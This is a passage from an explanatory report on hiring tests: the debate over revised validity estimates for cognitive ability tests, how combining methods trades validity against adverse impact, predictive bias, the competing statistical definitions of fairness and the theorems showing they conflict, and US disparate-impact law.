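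Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) make the sharpest critique in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They object that the revision inferred how much range restriction there should be when measurements were available. Most of the evidence for the 1998 figure comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a US government test whose manual reports the standard deviation in each sample. Hunter used those data in 1983 and found that scores within a typical sample varied only 0.67 times as much as scores in the working population. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that the correlation needs correcting when scores vary less, whatever the cause. One cause is that employers often revalidate tests they already use to hire. Another is that they dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, which narrows the range at both ends. Ones and Viswesvaran also argue that a deliberately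 conservative estimate is still biased.

Measurements should count for more than assumptions, but the other measurements mostly support the revision. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of Hunter's analysis on a later set of GATB studies with about as many people, roughly 38,000. The estimated standard deviation among applicants was 6% larger than among employees, compared with about 50% in Hunter's analysis. The paper also cites a reanalysis of the older reports that found a ratio of employees' to applicants' standard deviation of 0.77, where Hunter had 0.67. Applicants for any one job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce, and allowing for this raises the ratio to 0.86.

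Putting 0.86 into the formula above raises the validity of ability tests from 0.31 to about 0.35. A later method that Hunter and co-authors developed for indirect range restriction gives about 0.38 if the test's reliability is 0.8. So the revised estimate may well be somewhat too low, but reaching the old estimate of 0.51 would require more range restriction than these data show.

The critics also cite research that found about the same validities in predictive studies, which measure performance some time after the test, as in concurrent ones. This would suggest that range restriction affects both kinds equally, but many predictive studies never used the test to hire anyone. In their reply, Sackett and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis that separated these cases. Ability tests had an observed validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that did not use the test for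 hiring and 0.26 in those that did, the order that range restriction would produce.

Newer data suggest that the validity of cognitive ability tests is even lower. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a mean validity of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Ones and Viswesvaran, who saw an early version, suspected that studies promoting new kinds of tests dominated the sample and made ability tests look weak. Sackett's group then checked whether the validity of ability tests differed between studies that had found an advantage for a new test and the other studies, and found no difference.

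The decline may have more to do with who applies than with how much ability matters at work. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that they fell sharply over time, both before and after correction. They attribute the drop to education. When employers use a degree as a proxy for ability, applicants for a given job differ less in ability, so a test has fewer differences to detect. If they are right, an employer that drops its degree requirement may find that an ability test predicts performance better than the recent averages suggest.

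Another objection, made by Kulikowski (2023) in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, is that the revision does not account for job complexity, which matters because ability tests tend to predict performance better in complex work. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, stress that the revised figures measure how well tests predict supervisors' ratings. In older data they reanalysed, ability tests had a validity of 0.27 for ratings but 0.49 for hands-on tests, in which workers do job tasks under observation. In a large US Army study, the validities were 0.15 for a ratings measure and above 0.6 for technical proficiency.

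Sackett and colleagues agree that ability tests may be much better at predicting technical skill and success in training. They add that a hands-on test shows what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, while ratings reflect what they usually do. The estimated loss in predicted performance from making outcomes more equal therefore depends on which kind of performance the employer wants to predict. If new hires need a year of expensive training, dropping an ability test could cause a considerably larger loss than the table shows.

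The dispute continues, and in 2025 several of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues), which argues for continued use of the tests. But for supervisor-rated performance across ordinary jobs, a validity between about 0.2 and 0.4 now has better support than 0.51.

### Combining two methods

Employers seldom rely on one score. If they standardise two scores and add them with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the validity of the total is

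(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*₁₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two validities and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the scores. The group difference of the total is

(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*₁₂).

With more methods, the numerator has one term for each method, and the sum under the square root includes each squared weight and a doubled term for each pair of methods.

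If standardized scores on an ability test (*r* = 0.31, *d* = 0.79) and a structured interview (*r* = 0.42, *d* = 0.23) correlate at 0.2, their sum, with weights of 1 each, has a standard deviation of √2.4, or 1.55. The combined validity is (0.31 + 0.42)/1.55 = 0.47, and the group difference is (0.79 + 0.23)/1.55 = 0.66.

The combined *d* is higher than 0.51, the average of 0.79 and 0.23. The gaps between group averages add up in full, but total scores vary less than they would if the two measures were perfectly correlated, because some people score high on one and low on the other. Adding a measure with a small group difference to an ability test therefore reduces adverse impact less than many employers expect.

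The next table compares several options. The impact ratio assumes a cutoff that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group. The last column instead assumes that the employer selects the top 20% of the whole pool, and gives their expected performance in standard deviations above the average applicant. If scores are normally distributed, this group averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the selection score, so its expected performance is 1.40 times the validity.

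| Selection score | *r* | *d* | Impact ratio | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test alone | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Interview alone | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Interview and ability test, equal weights | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Interview and ability test, best-predicting weights | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Interview and integrity test, equal weights | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

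Dropping the ability test from the equally weighted pair lowers the average hire's performance by 0.07 standard deviations. If supervisors' ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, that is about 0.06 of a point. About 74 of every 100 people selected by interview alone would perform above the median applicant, compared with 77 of those selected using both. An employer hiring thousands of people might care about that difference, but nobody would notice it in a single team.

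The effect on who passes is much larger. If 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants apply and 200 White applicants pass, about 142 Black applicants pass with the interview alone and about 67 with the equally weighted pair. A ratio of 0.8 would require 160. To reach that ratio with the interview alone, the employer would have to pass about 44% of White applicants. If the true *d* for interviews is 0.4, the ratio is 0.54 when 20% of White applicants pass.

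Equal weights are also a poor compromise here, because weighting the ability test at 0.24 and the interview at 0.37, the best weights for prediction alone, improves both the validity and the impact ratio. With the old validities of 0.51 for both methods, equal weights predicted performance best, and removing the ability test lowered predicted performance by 0.21 standard deviations, about three times the current estimate.

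The dispute over ability tests matters most for this calculation. The table below varies only the test's validity, keeping the interview's validity at 0.42 and the combined *d* at 0.66.

| Assumed validity of ability test | Validity of equally weighted pair | Performance gained over interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (data from this century) | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 0.31 (revised estimate) | 0.47 | 0.07 |
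| 0.38 (revised, with moderate correction) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.51 (1998 estimate) | 0.60 | 0.25 |

If the test's validity is 0.22, adding it at equal weight roughly halves the impact ratio and slightly worsens prediction. If its validity is 0.51, leaving it out makes prediction meaningfully worse. The critics would probably also correct the interview's validity upwards, which would somewhat reduce the gain from adding the test.

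### Dropping or replacing ability tests

Sackett and colleagues (2023) make the same comparison with six methods: ability tests, biodata, conscientiousness questionnaires, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests. Under the older estimates, the best combination has a validity of 0.66, which falls to 0.46 when ability tests are given no weight. Under the revised estimates, it falls from 0.61 to 0.56.

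That loss of 0.05 comes from removing the ability test without replacing it. Sackett and colleagues also compared combinations with the same number of methods and found virtually the same average validity with and without ability tests. The integrity test in the first table shows why, because it has the same estimated validity as the ability test. If both correlate equally with the interview, replacing the ability test with the integrity test leaves validity unchanged and cuts the combined *d* from 0.66 to 0.21.

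Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, reach the same conclusion in a fuller analysis. Leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 still requires giving up some validity, though less than researchers used to think. They argue that attention should now shift to the group differences that the other methods produce.

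This helps employers that can use those methods, but automated screening often can't use them in the form researchers studied. Job knowledge tests and work samples make little sense for beginners the company will train. Empirically keyed biodata need a large sample of past employees. People conducted the structured interviews behind the 0.42, and an employer can't have its staff interview all 2,400 applicants for a position.

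Software can now conduct or score interviews at that scale, but its validity needs separate evidence. The revision covered only methods with existing meta-analyses, so it also left out game-based tests and language models that score text. An employer that replaces an ability test with a vendor's game can't assume the game is as valid as a structured interview.

### Whether a score predicts equally well for each group

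All these calculations assume that the same score predicts the same performance in every group. Researchers check this by comparing each group's regression line relating scores to performance, a method Cleary proposed in 1968. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2024), define predictive bias as a difference between those lines. A test over-predicts for a group if its members perform worse than a common line predicts, and under-predicts if they perform better.

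Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, explain that estimates of predictive bias depend on the group differences in test scores and performance and on the test's validity. If the groups' regression lines have equal slopes, the gap between the lines is the performance difference minus the product of the validity and the test difference. Suppose performance ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations. With a test difference of 0.79 and a validity of 0.31, the test predicts a performance difference of 0.24, so it over-predicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.06. With a validity of 0.51, it predicts a difference of 0.40 and under-predicts that group's performance by 0.10. The dispute over range restriction therefore also affects conclusions about bias.

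Most research finds that cognitive ability tests over-predict Black applicants' performance. Aguinis and co-authors showed in 2010 that the standard statistical procedure could create this result, because it tends to miss differences in slope and to find nonexistent differences in intercept (the height of the line). Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided that procedure and still found that the tests typically over-predicted African Americans' performance in both simple and complex jobs. Other things being equal, lower validities such as those in the revision would strengthen this finding.

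The evidence for Hispanic applicants is less settled. Berry and co-authors estimated in 2020 that ability tests under-predict their job performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would mean a common cutoff unfairly rejects some of them. Sackett, Zhang and Berry later examined 119 GATB studies that recorded all three quantities for the same people and found over-prediction, depending on the corrections applied.

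Bias may also vary from place to place. In college admissions, where far more data exist, Aguinis and Culpepper found differences in both intercept and slope between White students and Black and Latinx students. Earlier work with the same data found that the pattern varied between colleges even after allowing for chance and range restriction. These studies are about predicting first-year grades, so they are only indirect evidence about jobs.

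Over-prediction doesn't prove that a test is fair to a group, because nearly all the job studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and biased ratings can make an accurate test appear to over-predict.

A test with no predictive bias can produce a much larger gap in pass rates than in performance. With a validity of 0.31 and a *d* of 0.79, equal prediction implies a performance gap of only 0.24. If an employer could select on actual performance and passed the top 20% of the higher-performing group, the impact ratio would be 0.69, compared with 0.26 for the test. Most of that shortfall arises because the groups differ more on what the test measures than in job performance.

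### Applying the averages to one job

A meta-analytic average can be a poor guide to a selection method's validity for a particular job. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the validity of structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, since about one setting in ten falls below 0.18 and one in ten above 0.66. Empirically keyed biodata average 0.38, but their low end is 0.26 rather than 0.18, so a cautious employer might reasonably prefer them.

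Some of this variation comes from the quality of the method. A "structured interview" can mean carefully designed questions asked by trained interviewers, or a list of questions written the day before. Some comes from the criterion, because studies often don't say what "overall performance" included. The job can matter too. Agreeableness, for instance, may help more in teamwork than in solitary work. Sackett and colleagues recommend using the averages to find promising methods, and looking for studies of similar jobs before assuming any particular validity.

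A local study helps, but its estimates are imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 employees, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.11 to 0.47. An employer would need performance data on roughly 1,000 people, or more if the ratings are noisy, to reliably detect that adding an ability test raises validity from 0.42 to 0.47. Few employers have that many people in one role, so most will have to choose between options this close without knowing which predicts better in their own company.

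The group difference is easier to measure, because every applicant has a score and the employer doesn't have to wait for performance data. With 200 applicants from each group, the employer can estimate *d* to within about 0.2. It should use its own applicant pool, since recruiting, earlier screening steps and the kind of job all affect who applies and who is left to be scored. It also can't use the published Black–White figures to predict differences by sex, age or disability.

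## Choosing a definition of fairness

A test that predicts performance equally well for two groups can produce a much larger gap in pass rates than in performance. Whether that makes it unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Between 1966 and 1976, soon after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing proposed most of the definitions now in use. Computer scientists arrived at many of the same formulas about forty years later, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*.

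### Four definitions applied to one test

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take a test with a validity of 0.4. One group's average score is one standard deviation below the other's, so *d* is 1. One regression line predicts performance for both groups, so their average performance differs by 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 standard deviations. The employer passes everyone who scores above the higher-scoring group's average, and counts people as successful if they would perform better than that group's average.

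| Out of 1,000 applicants | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed in the job | 500 | 345 |
| Pass the test | 500 | 159 |
| Pass and would succeed | 316 | 93 |

Cleary's definition (1968) concerns prediction. At every score, average performance must be the same in both groups:

E(performance given score *s*, group 1) = E(performance given score *s*, group 2).

Cleary's definition of fairness rests on the moral idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever earns it, so that people with equal prospects get equal decisions. This test is fair by that definition because the same regression line fits both groups.

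Thorndike (1971) compared the number of people selected with the number who could do the job:

P(pass) / P(success) is the same in both groups.

The ratio is 500/500, or 1, in the higher-scoring group and 159/345, or 0.46, in the other, so the test is unfair by this definition. The moral idea is that each group should receive places in proportion to its share of capable people. Thorndike thought fairness depended on how an employer uses a test, so changing the cutoffs could make the same test fair.

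Cole's definition, from 1973, starts with the applicants who would succeed:

P(pass given success) is the same in both groups.

Here 63% of the capable people in the higher-scoring group pass, compared with 27% in the lower-scoring group. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole argued that people who could do the job are entitled to the same chance of selection whatever their group.

Darlington (1971) thought that statistics alone could not settle the matter. An employer should decide how much it values selecting people from a particular group and then select on predicted values of

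*Y* − *kC*,

where *Y* is performance, *C* is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority group, and *k* is the weight the employer chooses. If *k* is 0.2, a minority applicant is as desirable as a majority applicant whose predicted performance is 0.2 higher. The moral idea is that representation has a value of its own, which the employer should state openly.

The next table shows the cutoff for the lower-scoring group that satisfies each rule when the higher-scoring group's cutoff is fixed. The last column gives the *k*, in standard deviations of performance, that would produce the same cutoffs.

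| Rule | Cutoff for lower-scoring group | Number who pass, of 1,000 | Capable applicants who pass | Passing applicants who would succeed | Equivalent *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff (fair by Cleary) | Same | 159 | 27% | 59% | 0 |
| Thorndike | 0.60 lower | 345 | 51% | 51% | 0.24 |
| Cole | 0.89 lower | 456 | 63% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Equal pass rates | 1.00 lower | 500 | 67% | 46% | 0.40 |

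In the higher-scoring group, 63% of capable applicants pass and 63% of those who pass would succeed. The choice of definition therefore roughly triples the number of people who pass from the lower-scoring group, with no change to the test or the applicants. It also sets a trade-off between predicted performance and passing more people from that group, even if the employer never calculates *k*. Under Cole's rule, the last person to pass from the lower-scoring group is predicted to perform 0.36 standard deviations below the last person to pass from the higher-scoring group.

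Cole's own examples suggest that favouring a group can lower the expected success rate of those selected only modestly when that group is a small part of the pool. Each example has 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 openings. In one, where a single regression line fits both groups, a single cutoff selects 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's rule selects 13.3%, and Cole's selects 16.4%. Across five such examples, the largest drops in the expected success rate of everyone selected were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%, compared with a rule that sets the same minimum chance of success for both groups.

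In the example where the rate fell to 75%, the test predicted poorly for the minority group. A rule that treated equal predictions equally selected no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded.

### The machine-learning versions

Most of the definitions that software developers use match one from this earlier period. The table follows Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison.

| Machine-learning name | What must be the same in both groups | Closest earlier definition |
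|---|---|---|
| Calibration | P(success given score), at every score | Cleary (1968) |
| Predictive parity | P(success given pass) | Linn (1973) |
| Equal opportunity | P(pass given success) | Cole (1973) |
| Equalised odds | P(pass given success) and P(pass given failure) | Petersen and Novick (1976) |
| Demographic parity, or statistical parity | P(pass) | One of several that Darlington listed in 1971 |

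Some of the matches are approximate. Cleary's definition is about average performance and calibration is about the probability of success, and the two are equivalent only under assumptions such as normally distributed scores and performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern counterpart to Thorndike's rule.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. In the worked example, 63% of those who pass from the higher-scoring group would succeed, compared with 59% from the lower-scoring group. Both groups face the same cutoff, but those who pass from the lower-scoring group tend to have scores closer to it. To equalise the two percentages, the employer would have to raise the lower-scoring group's cutoff by about 0.3 standard deviations. That would reduce that group's passes from 159 to about 95, which few people who object to the original result would consider an improvement.

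Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity to machine learning as alternatives to demographic parity. They had two objections to demographic parity. First, an employer could achieve equal pass rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Second, a perfect predictor would pass exactly the people who would succeed, so demographic parity rules it out if the groups' success rates differ, while equalised odds always allows it.

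They also argued that their definitions make the decision-maker bear the consequences of poor prediction, which the decision-maker can improve by collecting better data. Cole had made the same argument in the 1970s. If the employer in the example found a test with a validity above 0.4, it could pass fewer people who would go on to fail.

Two other definitions concern individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two applicants,

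difference in treatment ≤ *L* × distance between the applicants,

where *L* is a constant and the distance measures how much they differ for the job in question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this moves the question to the choice of distance. Two programmers with equal skills, one of whom took three years off to raise children, are identical under one reasonable measure and quite different under another.

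Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the same person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. For an applicant with characteristics *x* and group *a*, and any other group *a*′, the condition is

P(prediction if group were *a*, given *x* and *a*) = P(prediction if group were *a*′, given *x* and *a*).

To check this, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in the application. The analyst infers the applicant's background traits from the data, changes the group in the model, and then recalculates everything the group influences. This changes more than the name on a résumé. If being a woman made an applicant less likely to study mathematics, her male counterpart in the model may have a mathematics degree that she lacks.

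"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example of how deleting the group label can backfire. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices using car colour but ignores race will overcharge that group. Including race in the model lets it separate the two reasons for owning a red car, which removes the unfairness under simple linear assumptions.

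### Recent definitions for hiring

Recent work on recruiting software often uses a compromise called conditional demographic parity, which requires equal pass rates only among comparable applicants. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) collected definitions of fairness from people involved in such systems. Most of the definitions focused on job seekers, some on hiring companies, and none on recruiters. Based on the answers, the study defined fairness for job seekers as conditional demographic parity, where selection among qualified candidates is independent of gender. It defined fairness for companies as an equal chance of receiving qualified candidates for similar positions, regardless of the company's size or popularity.

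*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) applies the same measure separately to the candidates that an algorithm recommends and to those that recruiters then contact. This is useful because either step can introduce a gap.

Conditional demographic parity has little content until an employer has written down what "qualified" means and defended that definition. If everyone in the database counts as qualified, the measure becomes ordinary demographic parity. If "qualified" means "would succeed in the job", it becomes Cole's equal opportunity. If it means "scored above the cutoff", any employer that passes everyone above the cutoff satisfies the measure automatically, including the one in the worked example.

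A ranked list that is fair at one cutoff may not be fair at another. In 1973, Jones proposed a stricter standard that requires each group to have the same share of the top *n* by score as it would have of the top *n* by actual performance, for every list length *n*. This standard suits software whose users stop reading at different points, but it requires performance data detailed enough to rank people.

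*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies both statistical parity and equal opportunity to automated shortlists. In its data, men and women are equally represented in the reference scores that the model should reproduce, so the gender balance of the shortlist is a reasonable measure of fairness. But data like these can't show what an employer should do when the outcome differs between groups, which is when the definitions conflict.

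### Why the definitions conflict

Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are incompatible except in special cases. His proof used correlations, but the idea is easier to see with average gaps. Let *g* be the groups' gap in performance and *r* the test's validity. Assuming normal distributions, the gap in test scores that each definition permits is approximately:

- *g*/*r* for Cleary
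- *g* for Thorndike
- *g* × *r* for a third definition on Darlington's list, closely related to Cole's and to equalised odds.

In the worked example, these are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.16. They are equal only if *r* is 1, meaning the test predicts perfectly, or *g* is 0, meaning the groups perform equally well.

The best-known modern results came from a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The software's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

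Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score generally can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would succeed. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal *p*. Let *x* be the average score of those who would fail and *y* the average score of those who would succeed. Then

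(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

The conditions on averages require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. With the base rates in the worked example, 0.5 and 0.345, this gives two equations:

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.655*x* + 0.345*y* = 0.345

Their only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the score identifies every success and failure with certainty. The other exception is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical, so many values of *x* and *y* satisfy them. Calibration also conflicts with equal average scores whenever base rates differ, because each group's average has to match its own base rate.

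Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for pass/fail decisions. Let PPV be the share of those who pass who would succeed, FNR the share of capable people who fail the screen, and FPR the share of unsuitable people who pass it. Counting the people in each category gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates of suitable applicants, they must have different false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.63 and an FNR of 0.37, 37% of unsuitable applicants would pass in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but only 19% in a group with a base rate of 0.345. The same constraint applies to any algorithm and to human decisions.

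A false positive in criminal justice can put a defendant in jail, but in hiring it gives an applicant an opportunity. The more serious error for applicants is a false negative, which rejects someone who could have done the job.

### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out exact equality, but an employer may accept small gaps. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that nearly meeting their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How close these must be to equal or perfect depends on the tolerance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) found that many combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV are possible with a tolerance of 5 percentage points when base rates are less than 20 points apart.

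They then looked for real cases in five datasets on subjects such as exams, loans and employment. A solution existed for a list of any length when they predicted employment in New York, where base rates differed by about 8 points between racial groups. There was no solution for a German exam in Ukraine, where the gap between rural and urban students was 18 points. There was also none for a Ukrainian exam with a gap of only 6 points between the sexes, probably because few students of either sex had the outcome. Shorter lists generally made a solution easier to find.

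This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Bell and colleagues found their solutions by searching for suitable sets of people in data that already recorded each person's outcome. An employer doesn't know in advance who will succeed, and a test with a validity of 0.4 may have no cutoffs that produce such a set.

A fixed tolerance can also hide a large disparity when few people pass. If the employer in the worked example used a single cutoff that passed 3% of the higher-scoring group, the groups would differ by at most 5 points on FPR, FNR and PPV, but 30 people would pass from one group and 2 from the other.

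*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. In the paper's experiments, this reduced predictive performance only slightly. An employer can use such a method to see how much these criteria conflict in its own data, but the employer still has to decide which remaining gap matters most.

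The theorems don't help with choosing a definition of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

### The moral arguments

People who emphasise merit and equal treatment generally favour one cutoff and a calibrated score. If two applicants from different groups both score half a standard deviation below the higher-scoring group's average, they have the same predicted performance, but under Cole's cutoffs one passes and the other fails. The philosopher Hedden, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, considers calibration the only statistical condition that fairness requires. Without it, the same score is stronger evidence about members of one group than of another.

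Hu (2025) replies that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and White people, will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. An employer could also produce calibrated scores by giving every applicant their own group's success rate, which would ignore everything else about the individual. So calibration can't be sufficient for fairness, though it may be necessary.

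Supporters of equal opportunity object that the employer chooses the test, but much of the harm from a weak one falls on capable people who score poorly on it. Cleary's definition permits a test gap of *g*/*r*, the performance gap divided by the test's validity, so a test that predicts less well may show a larger gap. If the performance gap is 0.4 standard deviations and validity falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the permitted test gap rises from one standard deviation to two. Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, similarly object to using a model that predicts less well for disadvantaged groups when its developer could correct this without making predictions unreasonably worse for everyone else.

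This view treats everyone above the success threshold as equally good, a limitation Cole acknowledged, and the threshold itself can be manipulated. *A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance in Thorndike's Standard* shows that a suitable definition of acceptable performance can make any disparity fit Thorndike's rule. In its worked example, the original cutoff becomes fair by that rule if "success" means performing as well as about the top 1% of the higher-scoring group. An employer that adopts either Thorndike's or Cole's definition should therefore set the success threshold before it sees the pass rates.

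Others see selection as a way to remedy past injustice. If exclusion from good schools and jobs produced the gap in performance, a rule that reproduces the gap continues the injustice. A Portland State University course outline, *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, lists "righting a social wrong" among the reasons for adjusting scores. This view supports demographic parity or a positive *k*. The US Employment Service in effect applied demographic parity from 1981 by ranking people within their own ethnic group, until Congress banned the practice in 1991.

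Cole replied that employers using quotas and weights can overlook whether people will succeed, and that many failures could outweigh the social benefit of selecting them. Hardt and colleagues' objection about careless selection also applies here, though Darlington's version partly addresses it because the employer still selects the applicants with the best predictions within each group. Stating *k* also lets critics see how much predicted performance the employer is willing to give up.

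A more radical position is that the criterion itself, recorded success, is suspect. Every group definition in the table above except demographic parity treats it as the truth. Thorndike complained in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased criterion. Suppose supervisors in the worked example underrate the lower-scoring group by 0.2 standard deviations. The real performance gap is then 0.2 standard deviations, and about 421 of the group's 1,000 members would succeed, not 345. The test is fair by Cleary's definition when judged against the ratings, but it underpredicts the group's true performance.

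Kusner and colleagues go further and would base decisions on factors that group membership does not cause, if group membership affects even an accurately measured outcome, for example through discrimination earlier in life. This can be a drastic remedy for an employer, because the job may require a skill on the first day even if people acquired it through unequal schooling. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some such factors, but then someone has to decide which effects of group membership are legitimate.

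The causal model is also open to dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that society steers men towards mathematics so strongly that studying it is part of what being male means. If so, analysts can't change a person's sex in the model while holding everything else fixed. Weinberger replies that they can still study the effects of the signals other people use to identify someone's sex or race.

Some critics doubt that formulas are the right place to look for fairness. Green and Hu say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that the field needs to reform its methods rather than choose among limited definitions. This warning is useful to an employer that could widen its recruiting or train people after hiring them. But screening software still needs a cutoff, and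 an employer that doesn't choose a definition will usually end up with one cutoff for everybody.

The testing researchers of the 1970s did not resolve the disagreement either. A journal devoted its March 1976 issue to it, and research on formal definitions nearly stopped afterward. In a 1978 report for the US aviation authorities, *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, Lewis concluded that the choice "must remain a subjective one" based on the testing agency's goals. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test was fair.

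### What an employer can measure

The choice also depends on what data the employer has. Demographic parity requires only each applicant's group and result, so an employer can check it as soon as it makes its decisions. Predictive parity also requires job performance data, but only for applicants who passed, and the employer will eventually have that data for those it hires.

The selective-labels problem makes equal opportunity and equalised odds much harder to check. In the worked example, if the employer hired everyone who passed, it would see the 93 successes from the lower-scoring group but not the 252 capable people it had turned away. It can aim for equal opportunity, but it cannot tell whether it has achieved it unless it hires some low scorers at random or extrapolates from the people it hired.

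## Checking what discrimination law allows

Thorndike's rule, Cole's rule and equal pass rates all call for a lower cutoff for the lower-scoring group. A US employer can't lawfully set different cutoffs by race or sex. But a single cutoff can be illegal if it rejects one group much more often and the employer can't justify the test. Both restrictions come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They cover disparate treatment, which is treating applicants differently because of one of these traits, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification.

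Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow disparate-impact liability, although Congress hasn't changed the statute. An employer now has to consider what courts have held, what the government argues and who else can sue.

### When a neutral screen is unlawful

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in those jobs. The Supreme Court noted that 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

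In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win, and Congress partly reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act sets out three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

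The first step is hard for someone rejected by software, who rarely knows which component was responsible. The Act makes an exception when the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, and lets the applicant challenge the process as a whole. A model that combines thousands of inputs into one score plausibly qualifies for this exception.

When the stages can be separated, a balanced final result doesn't excuse a skewed early stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of White candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion, an impact ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its White ones. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. A diverse shortlist therefore may not protect an employer whose initial résumé filter has a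 low impact ratio.

The third step applies to the combinations of methods compared earlier. If an employer weighted an interview and an ability test equally, a rejected applicant could point out that replacing the ability test with an integrity test would more than double the impact ratio without changing the estimated validity. The employer would then need a good reason to refuse the switch.

Using the interview alone also improves the ratio but lowers validity, so the employer could reasonably argue that this alternative isn't equally effective. Disparate-impact law can therefore require an employer to justify its test and to adopt changes that improve the ratio without lowering predictive validity, but it generally doesn't require the employer to accept lower validity for a better ratio.

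### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

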